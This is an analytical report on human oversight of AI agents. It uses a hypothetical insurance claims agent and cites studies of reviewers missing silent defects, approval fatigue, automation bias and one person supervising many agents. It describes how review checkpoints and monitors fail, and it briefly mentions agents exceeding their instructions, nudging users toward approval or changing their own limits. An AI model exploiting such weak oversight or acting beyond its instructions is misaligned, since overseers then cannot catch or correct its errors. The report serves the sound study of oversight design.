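If a review costs $4, 2% of payments are wrong, half the money is unrecoverable and examiners catch half the errors, the threshold for review is $800. If examiners catch only a quarter of the errors, it rises to $1,600. An insurer that follows the formula would therefore review fewer payments when its reviewers are poor, though it might do better to fix their screens or their workload. The formula also counts only the insurer's money.

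Reversibility sometimes depends on context as well as on the type of action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent whose developers label each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. The effect of clicking a button varies, so a second language model judges each click. IMDA lists sending communications among irreversible actions, whereas Safin and Balta treat routing incoming mail to departments within a public office as reversible, because staff who receive a stray item can correct the mistake. The difference lies mostly in who receives the message, since a member who receives a wrong denial may cancel her treatment.

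The effect on a person needs its own rule because it can be large even when little money is involved, as with repeated requests to a sick member for the same document.

Uncertainty is the hardest criterion to automate, since a model can be confidently wrong. Yan built a classifier that uses the descriptions of an agent's tools to sort the tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where a user banned one category at a time, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier made most of its errors with high confidence. The insurer should therefore add signals from outside the model, such as a bounced email, a clinic the insurer has never paid, or two documents with different dates.

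The insurer might use these criteria to sort the agent's actions. The $800 threshold would be stricter than the current arrangement, in which a supervisor only watches payments.

| Action | Main reason | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy and past claims | Changes nothing | Automatic execution |
| Sends a first or second request for records | Small burden, but discloses some data | Automatic, with later sampling |
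| Pays a routine claim below $800 | Limited loss, partly recoverable | Automatic, with later sampling |
| Pays $800 or more, or pays a new clinic | Larger or less certain loss | Prior approval |
| Sends a third request for the same record | Burden on a sick member | Prior approval |
| Denies a claim | Serious effect on a person | Prior approval |
| Changes a member's bank details or its own limits | Could defeat the other controls | Prohibition |

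Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's framework, used a similar scheme for its internal IT requests. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These figures are for one company's help desk, where many mistakes are easy to fix, and an insurer would probably need more approvals.

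Dayos also scored each type of ticket by whether a person could realistically review it at each step. This criterion needs care because the insurer may be tempted to automate a harmful action that occurs too often for people to review, even though that frequency is a reason to keep the action away from the agent.

### Single actions, plans, monitoring and separate roles

Approving actions one at a time gives the examiner something concrete to judge, such as a particular letter to a member. The drawbacks are that the examiner gets many requests and sees each action in isolation. Standing rules, which people set in advance for whole types of action, should reduce the number of requests.

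Yan compared approaches to human oversight in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the agent's task. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another group decided only the cases an automated reviewer passed to them. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

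The people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than those asked to approve every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions were sent back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan recruited part of this group later, which weakens the comparison, and people running their own errands differ from trained examiners. But an insurer could easily repeat the pattern by answering every hard question in its risk rule with "ask an examiner".

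With plan approval, the reviewer judges the agent's whole plan before it starts work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives two examples. ACE, a research design, replaces step-by-step requests with one decision on an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. In the claims case, the plan might be to check coverage, request missing records, and propose a denial after ten days without an answer. An examiner who reads this plan could object that the member isn't at fault if a clinic doesn't reply, a problem she would be less likely to notice when reviewing a single file.

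However, she would approve the plan before anyone knew that the email address was wrong. A claims agent also chooses later steps based on what it finds, so a plan has to be vague to cover every case, and a precise one soon goes out of date. Plan approval therefore works best with a rule that sends departures from the plan back to the reviewer and a separate gate before serious actions.

An insurer can also have staff check an agent's work midway. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract figures from a client's tax and company documents and draft a memo on the source of the client's wealth. According to IMDA, staff review the work after the agents assess the documents, and again before anyone relies on the memo. A similar check on the claims agent's dates and documents could catch a misreading before the agent bases a denial on it.

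Monitoring with interruption avoids queues, but the supervisor needs time to step in between the agent's decision and its effect. If the insurer's bank sends payments at 5 p.m. each day, a supervisor has five hours to stop a payment the agent approves at noon, but only five minutes to stop one it approves at 4:55 p.m.

Khuperkar describes a practice in Indian banks where the employee who initiates a transaction, the "maker", never approves it, and a different employee, the "checker", does. Khuperkar would make the agent the maker and a named person the checker, which fits with any of the approaches above.

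The separation is easy to lose with agents. Suppose an examiner tells the agent to prepare a denial and then approves it herself. The log lists the agent as maker and the examiner as checker, but the examiner controlled both steps. Many current agents work roughly this way, because they request approval from the user who assigned the task. The insurer could prevent this by giving the agent its own login and sending its proposals to someone who neither assigned the task nor wrote the agent's rules.

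Organizations separate roles partly to prevent fraud, because a dishonest employee would need a colleague's help to commit it. An agent may email the wrong address by mistake, and a second person catches that only if she checks the address. A second agent would be a weaker check than a person if both agents run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

### What designers have built so far

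Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied the screens and controls of 22 agent systems. They chose interactive systems that worked in several steps, used tools or took actions, and were either open to the public or publicly documented in detail. Three of the researchers divided the systems among themselves, read the papers, watched demonstrations and tried the software where they could. They then grouped screenshots by function and found six recurring patterns, most of which have a known weakness:

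- Many systems display the agent's plan, reasoning and actions. The displayed reasoning may not be what produced the action, and too much detail can overwhelm the user.
- Some let the user interrupt the agent or take over. Designers then have to settle what happens to a half-finished step.
- A "watch mode" requires the user's supervision on sensitive sites, such as a bank's. A user can sit in front of the screen without paying attention.
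- Users can set their own rules for when the agent must ask. The agent may misapply an ambiguous rule or nudge the user towards approval.
- Some systems let users inspect and correct the agent's memory, though a developer could bury the option in a menu.
- Systems that give an agent deep access to a computer often show that it is working in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Few show whether the isolation is still intact.

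The sample included ChatGPT agent, Claude Code and several research prototypes, mostly for coding, browsing and research. It shows which controls exist, but Feng and colleagues didn't measure whether any of them prevent mistakes. The patterns also serve the person using the agent, who at the insurer is an employee. Even a system with all six patterns would give the member no way to see that the agent had written to the wrong address.

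Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators start with the controls that firms have the least commercial reason to build. A visible plan makes a product easier to use, so developers tend to add it anyway. An insurer buying claims software likewise gains much more from a screen that speeds up approval than from one that makes refusal easy.

Safin and Balta address regulated settings directly, but they offer a design argument with two public-sector examples, and they acknowledge that it still needs empirical testing. In one example, an agent sorts a public body's incoming mail. The designers considered having an expert confirm each dispatch, but left that checkpoint out of the working system as the classifier became more accurate. Now only items below a confidence threshold go to an expert. The paper doesn't give the threshold or the error rate, so readers can't judge whether the change was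 safe.

The other example is a system that matches applicants with public funding programmes. Before the search begins, the applicant checks the facts that the system has extracted, such as the project's location and the amount needed. If the system can't establish whether the applicant qualifies for a programme, it flags this and leaves the judgement to the applicant. The insurer could borrow this idea by showing the member what the agent has marked as missing before the agent proposes a denial, since she may well know the clinic's new address.

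### When an approval counts as a decision

An examiner can click "approve" without deciding anything. Like an auditor, she first needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a separate recorder captures the agent's tool calls, and the monitor never uses the agent's own account of them. For the knee scan, the agent's statement that "the clinic did not respond" is accurate but misleading, and the independent evidence is the mail server's record.

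She also needs time to read that evidence and the competence to understand it. IMDA suggests tracking response times, because very quick approvals may indicate fatigue or automation bias. If the correspondence takes two minutes to read and an examiner approves most denials in ten seconds, she can't be reading it. Her competence has to fit the case, as California's SB 1120 requires for decisions about medical necessity. For the knee scan, she might need to recognise an outdated clinic address.

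Finally, she needs the authority to refuse a draft and a workable alternative to approving it. Authority alone may not be enough. If she rejects a draft, the claim might go back to the agent, which proposes the same denial an hour later, or she might have to handle the whole claim herself while her manager still expects 120 files that day. In both cases, approving is the only practical way to clear her queue. A workable alternative would let her correct the draft, send it to a specialist, or take over the claim with time set aside for it.

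All of this has to happen before the action takes effect, because the examiner has a real choice only if rejecting the action would change what happens. If the agent has already sent a member's medical history to the wrong clinic, she learns of the disclosure from the approval request but can't prevent it by clicking "reject". She may still be able to repair some of the damage by asking the clinic to delete the file and telling the member.

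Some actions are only partly reversible. Once a payment has gone out, an examiner can only decide whether to recover the money. The insurer therefore has to place the human checkpoint before the first effect that it can't undo, which may come before the formal decision. For example, if a member's online account changes to "claim refused" as soon as the agent saves its draft, she may cancel her scan before an examiner has approved the denial letter.

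## How often does a human reviewer catch an agent's mistakes?

In two recent experiments with AI agents, reviewers missed most of the hidden errors. The key measure is the catch rate, the share of an agent's wrong actions that a reviewer stops. The hypothetical insurer's $800 threshold for reviewing payments assumed that examiners catch half of the incorrect payments, which now looks optimistic.

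### Checking finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the quality of the agent's code, which was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke a task requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

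Although participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed only 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 attempts, but often with a check that couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in only 35 attempts. In five of those they missed the defect anyway, and in four more they recognised it but failed to fix it.

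An examiner could make the same mistake with the knee scan. If she opens the policy and confirms that it requires a referral, she has done a real check, but it can't reveal that the email bounced.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses, so confidence was a poor guide to who had missed something. Time was a better one. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The seven advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience of working with agents made no detectable difference. Results varied even more by defect. Participants fixed the refund error 75% of the time and the hardest defect only 8% of the time, so no single catch rate applies to every kind of mistake.

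*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar habits in the everyday work of 17 developers interviewed in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent as it ran. They set limits and agreed a plan beforehand, then reviewed the result, often with shortcuts. Some treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because every line "looked legit".

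In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers checked agents' code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that other systems would rely on, while another was happy to let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reading everything takes a lot of effort because each correction may change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more than anyone can read. The interviews explain how a silent defect could get through, but self-reports can't measure how often that happens.

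### Supervising a web agent

People who watch an agent at work have a slightly different task, because they must notice problems while it is acting. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites that manipulate their visitors, for instance with a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Each of 16 tasks contained a different manipulative design. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and, for the other eight, supervised recorded video of OpenAI's web agent, Operator. They could pause the video, let it play to show approval, or skip ahead to object.

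Participants avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors than on their own for ten of the designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements in their text, which seems to include the four ties. For the pre-ticked box, the share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80%.

Much of the success in supervised runs was due to Operator itself. In tests without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the manipulative designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervised runs succeeded at least 91% of the time on those eleven. On the other five, where a supervisor matters most, people avoided the manipulation in 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25% of cases. Each figure comes from only about a dozen people.

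Several participants also looked only at the product the agent had chosen or the tab it had opened, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Many avoided a trap without recognising it because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. At the insurer, reviewers with this habit would stop denials that look strange, including some correct ones, and miss wrong denials that look routine.

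### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, until recently asked users by default to approve each command that could cause harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an AI model would instead approve or block most commands. Anthropic supported the decision with an experiment on 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor.

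The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful could run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomised the timing. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

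Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, published the figures to promote the new default, and reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the 13.6% figure wrong, but a developer guarding her own company's database might well do better than the testers, who had no projects of their own to protect.

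The automated check also blocked nearly all the commands that testers blocked. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 that it missed. Having a person review those 116 commands after the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. An insurer that has an examiner review what an automated filter lets through therefore can't assume that the combined miss rate is the product of the two separate miss rates.

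The automated check had a higher miss rate on real mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by staff using the agent. Anthropic wrote in that post that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and its August article still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

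If reviewers caught mistakes at the testers' rate, the insurer's formula would raise the threshold for reviewing a payment from $800 to about $2,900. A threshold that high would be a reason to improve the review before relying on it for any payment.

Data from ordinary use are consistent with light scrutiny but do not prove it. In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of individual requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they engage more with a plan than with its separate steps.

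A plan also contains more of the decisions that people want to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates, from about 400,000 sessions, that users make roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions from transcripts, so these figures are approximate.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests already switched off.

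Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to watching and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found this shift in usage data. Blockchain News reports that new users auto-approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic notes that part of the change may only be people adjusting a default setting they disliked. The interruption rate also does not show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

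### Professionals who receive AI advice

Programmers and paid testers don't hold licences or answer to a regulator. Research on professionals in regulated work mostly concerns systems that advise, and much of it predates agents. It gives little reason to think that professional status keeps reviewers from missing mistakes.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI they had. If they had been screening out discrimination, they should have followed the discriminatory AI less often. The 55% isn't a catch rate, though, because participants might have agreed with some of the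 advice anyway.

EU Policy Lab (2025) found that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't remove it. Participants' own biases still affected their choices. When interviewed, they also put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with that priority may see the fault in a recommendation and approve it anyway, and better screens or more time wouldn't change that. The insurer has the same problem if its examiners know that a wrong denial saves money.

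HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, yet participants' choices came to mirror the bias in the suggestions.

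Medical studies can measure this more cleanly because researchers can establish the right answer beforehand. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 main images. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but accuracy on the images with wrong suggestions was 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and only 46% for the very experienced.

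A reviewer can still improve on an AI at some tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice on it. If the claims agent reads dates more accurately than an examiner but judges doctors' letters less accurately, the examiner's review would help with the letters but might make the dates less accurate.

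In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they assign people tasks which, according to earlier research, people mostly can't perform. He also argued that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame onto front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts the system, which most current rules still don't do.

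### Four ways for a review to fail

Automation bias, approval fatigue, the rarity of errors and loss of skill all lead reviewers to approve mistakes. They work in different ways, so a fix for one may not help with another.

Automation bias can affect a reviewer who is neither tired nor hurried. The radiologists could see every image, but wrong suggestions still led them to make errors.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests. An examiner might open the correspondence for her first ten denials of the day but read only the summary for her hundredth. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this pattern, although the doubt about who reached the later requests still applies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises the possibility that fatigue also changes the agent. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when training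 or evaluating a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper does not show that this has happened.

Rare errors are hard to catch, even for someone who has just started work. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did, because people who learn to expect few targets stop looking sooner.

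Reviewers can catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to exert effort as an AI becomes more accurate, so the human and AI together may perform worse. Suppose 4% of the denials proposed by an AI claims agent are wrong, and a human examiner catches 60% of those. Then 1.6% of the proposed denials are wrong and still go out. If an update halves the agent's error rate to 2%, but the examiner makes less effort and catches only 10% of the errors, that figure rises to 1.8%.

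Loss of skill develops more slowly than fatigue, and rest doesn't reverse it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators who rarely do a task lose the ability to take it over, even though the system relies on them to do so. She described this as an irony of automation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

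The doctors were experienced, and the fall is large enough to matter to patients. However, the study was observational, and the AI's introduction may not explain the whole fall. The centres also became busier over the same period, and the patients examined without the AI may have differed from earlier patients. The study measured doctors' own detection and not their ability to catch the AI's errors, but an examiner who has become worse at reading referral letters would presumably find it harder both to assess them alone and to catch an AI's mistakes about them.

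The insurer could find out which failure it has by planting errors under different conditions. If an examiner catches an error when the agent's proposal is hidden but misses the same kind when it is visible, the likely cause is automation bias. If she catches a smaller share of errors in the late afternoon than in the morning, that points to fatigue. If she catches a larger share when errors become more common, that suggests she had stopped expecting them. If she can't decide the case correctly even when working alone with plenty of time, she needs training.

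### What might improve a reviewer's catch rate

Researchers have tested only some of the usual remedies, and mostly with AI advice instead of agents.

| Remedy | Main failure it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | Controlled test with AI advice |
| A visible signal that something failed | Silent errors | Small, suggestive result with a coding agent |
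| Showing reviewers their past results | Failure to look for the right thing | Improvement with a coding agent, but no comparison group |
| Seeded errors | Rare errors; also measures the others | Long use in airport screening; a proposal for agents |
| Breaks and rotation | Approval fatigue | A proposal for agents |
| Regular work without the AI | Loss of skill | A proposal for agents |

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. In one version, participants made their own decision before the AI's suggestion appeared. In others, they had to ask for the suggestion or wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with adding an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

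For the knee scan, an examiner would read the file and record "pay", "deny" or "ask the clinic" before she saw the agent's draft. That would take about as long as deciding the claim herself, so the insurer would lose much of the time the agent saves. It could reserve the method for high-stakes denials and a random sample of others. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests, but doesn't test, a lighter version in which the screen shows a question, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.

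Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but not when the defect was silent. It is much less clear whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though only six people were in the second group. Across all tasks, participants did about as well before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

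If attention fades that quickly, occasional warnings to stay alert won't achieve much. The insurer would do better to make silent errors visible, for instance by putting a red flag on any denial where an email bounced.

Showing people their results may help for longer. The catch rate in the coding study nearly doubled between the rounds, though participants' average confidence barely changed. The gain came mainly from participants recognising more of the defects that their tests could reveal. One participant concluded from the first-round results that the tasks might contain traps, and then checked more thoroughly. But everyone received results, so practice could account for some of the gain. Participants were also in an experiment where two of every three tasks had a defect, which would tend to make people suspicious.

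Seeded errors would let an insurer give that kind of feedback on real work. Airports have long tested screeners similarly, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the screener reacts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that an organisation treat a missed seeded error as grounds for a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

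Measuring an examiner's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If she catches 25 of 50, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. To reliably detect a fall from 50% to 40%, the insurer would need nearly 400 planted errors in each of the two periods it compares. It could reach that number by pooling its examiners' results, but it would then know less about each examiner.

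Seeding may also make examiners look harder, because they meet errors more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed denials, the 50 planted errors raise the share of wrong ones from 2% to nearly 7%. The extra scrutiny is welcome if the seeding continues. If the insurer runs the test for only one month, the result will probably overstate the share of errors its examiners catch during the rest of the year.

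There are sensible reasons for breaks, rotation and regular unaided work, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* doesn't measure whether they improve people's oversight of agents. The colonoscopy study suggests that unaided practice is worthwhile but doesn't show how much is enough. An insurer could test this by having some examiners decide one file in twenty without the agent's help, then comparing the share of the agent's mistakes they catch with the share caught by colleagues who always use the agent.

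### From code to claims

The insurer can't put 14% or 51% into its own formula, because reviewing claims differs from coding, and some of the differences favour its examiners. They are trained in the work and, unlike a developer who wants her program to run, don't benefit from getting one particular task finished. They have a few minutes for each file, whereas a developer may answer a request in seconds. The experiments also had low stakes. A participant in the coding study said the tasks didn't seem to deserve more effort, but an examiner who knows that a patient is waiting for a scan might try harder.

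Other differences make the examiner's job harder. Each coding task involved a single function that participants could read in a few minutes, while the claims agent's mistake may be many steps back, in a document she has no particular reason to open. She may also work under a quota, unlike the participants.

The four mechanisms will probably carry over better than the percentages. Radiologists showed automation bias, and bankers and recruiters let discriminatory advice through, so familiarity with the work protects only partly against these errors. Domain knowledge did help the radiologists and the programmers. An insurer therefore has good reason to assign medical denials to people who know the medicine, as California's SB 1120 requires, but weak grounds for assuming that qualified reviewers will reliably catch mistakes.

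The largest difference may be in whether and when people learn of a mistake. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test, and the developer learns from it. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it, though it does see which loans go bad. A doctor may not learn for years that she missed a growth. An insurer learns of a wrong denial only if the member complains, and a member who was wrongly paid has little reason to report it.

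## What happens when one person supervises many agents?

An insurer saves little if each agent needs its own full-time examiner, so one person will usually supervise several agents, or several copies of the same one. Robotics researchers have long studied this arrangement, and their main measure is fan-out, the number of robots or agents one operator can keep working at once. Fan-out helps with staffing plans, but it doesn't count the mistakes the operator misses.

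### How fan-out works

Suppose a robot can work alone for 20 minutes before its performance drops too low. This is its neglect time. The operator then needs 4 minutes, the interaction time, to get it going again. While the first robot works alone, she has time to serve five others, so she can run six in total:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1 = \frac{20}{4} + 1 = 6$$

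In practice, robots also wait for attention. The operator may take a while to notice that one has stopped and to remember what it was doing. A later version of the formula adds this waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 4 minutes, the result is

$$\frac{20}{4 + 4} + 1 = 3.5$$

The correction is rough because the formula counts a robot's time in a queue the same way as refocusing time, even though queueing doesn't occupy the operator the way refocusing does. Still, it shows how quickly small delays reduce the number of robots one operator can supervise.

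The same calculation applies to the claims agent. If an agent works for 20 minutes before it proposes a denial, and an examiner takes 4 minutes to read the file, she can keep six agents busy. If she approves each denial in ten seconds without opening the file, her fan-out rises to 121, but she no longer catches any errors.

Neglect time is misleading for a similar reason. An operator can see that a robot needs help when it drives into a wall and stops, but a claims agent that has misread a date keeps working normally. The insurer would probably measure how long the agent runs before it asks for help, which may be much longer than it runs before making a mistake. By that measure, an agent that never asked for help would have unlimited fan-out.

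Perkins (2025) argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a University of West Florida dissertation, that older formulas also overestimate how many robots keep working. Neglect time combines how long a robot can work unaided with how long the operator chooses to leave it alone, and Perkins separates the two. The robot's capability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the actual figure depends on how well the operator's attention matches that capability. For example, an operator who checks a 20-minute robot every five minutes wastes most of the time it could work alone, while one who leaves it for 40 minutes leaves it idle half the time. In three experiments, the new model predicted fan-out more accurately than the older ones did. By this account, a more capable agent won't let an examiner supervise more agents unless she also changes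 how she divides her attention.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

A much higher figure comes from trials run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two commanders at the final trial, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commanders mostly took turns directing a swarm of small drones and ground vehicles through a mock town to find coded tags that stood for hostile people, explosives and other targets. The commander on duty wore a virtual reality headset and couldn't see the vehicles directly. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

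Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to calculate a workload score out of 100 and classed scores of 60 or above as overload. Only 3.2% of 12,181 usable scores reached that level. In the Oregon State University podcast *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says overload lasted three to five minutes at a time and typically came in very stressful situations, such as a day of 29-mile-an-hour winds.

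The result is encouraging, but it rests on two people who had been on the project team since it began in 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and Hamell's team estimated visual workload using average values from an existing model, although the commander's job was largely visual. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Both commanders ran the swarm together when it had its most physical vehicles, 140. Most importantly, the team measured the commanders' workload, not the share of the vehicles' mistakes they noticed.

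The task was also unusually easy to group. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* explains that commanders chose a "play" and adjusted it, like a quarterback in American football, rather than steering individual vehicles. If the play was to survey the outside of a building, for example, software assigned it to nearby vehicles with the right cameras. Preparing a play briefly raised the commander's workload, but starting a plan that the team had written before the mission barely changed it.

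Many of the vehicles were also interchangeable. A drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home without involving the commander. Icons showed each vehicle's battery level and whether it was still in contact, so the commander could see many failures at a glance. The mission could succeed even if some vehicles dropped out.

Claims and credit files lack most of these features. A drone search may well find its target even if 5 of 100 drones don't finish, but when an insurer wrongly denies 5 of 100 valid claims, five people go without money it owes them, however well it handled the other 95. A wrong denial also produces no warning comparable to a drone's low-battery icon. A bank can't swap in a similar applicant when something goes wrong with a loan application, because each applicant has their own income, debts and history.

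An examiner can do some of her work well on groups of cases. If 40 proposed denials all cite missing records from the same clinic, seeing them together may reveal an outdated address that she would have overlooked in any single file. She could then stop all 40 with one decision, but approving them all at once would be much riskier, because one member may truly have no referral while another's is in the file under a misspelt name. Perkins found a similar trade-off with robots. Operators must command groups to work at large scale, but they then see less of each robot and have less control over it. The insurer could let examiners group cases to stop or investigate them, and still require a separate decision for each denial.

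### Several coding agents at once

Evidence on language-model agents comes from software development, where people already run several at a time. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, first interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft Research. Eight said they usually ran three coding sessions at once, and most of the group ran between two and four. The developers failed to notice when an agent stalled or needed an answer, forgot which session was doing what, and struggled to resume their work after an interruption.

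The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to help with this. It shows which tasks depend on one another, logs each agent's work, and has a dashboard that highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers and researchers from the company tried it, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each participant had 20 minutes to work on six tasks in each of two small apps. They used ParallelPilot for one app and only an ordinary coding assistant for the other, and the researchers varied the order.

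| Average result for 16 participants | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help, self-rated from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, self-rated from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent, self-rated from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

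The first three improvements are statistically significant, but the last two are small enough that they could be due to chance. Participants got better at noticing when an agent needed their intervention, but their ability to correct the agent did not clearly improve.

The experiment didn't measure whether participants caught errors. Long and colleagues left code review out of the task and checked only that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code, so the extra tasks may have contained the usual number of silent defects, or more. When asked which arrangement made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary assistant.

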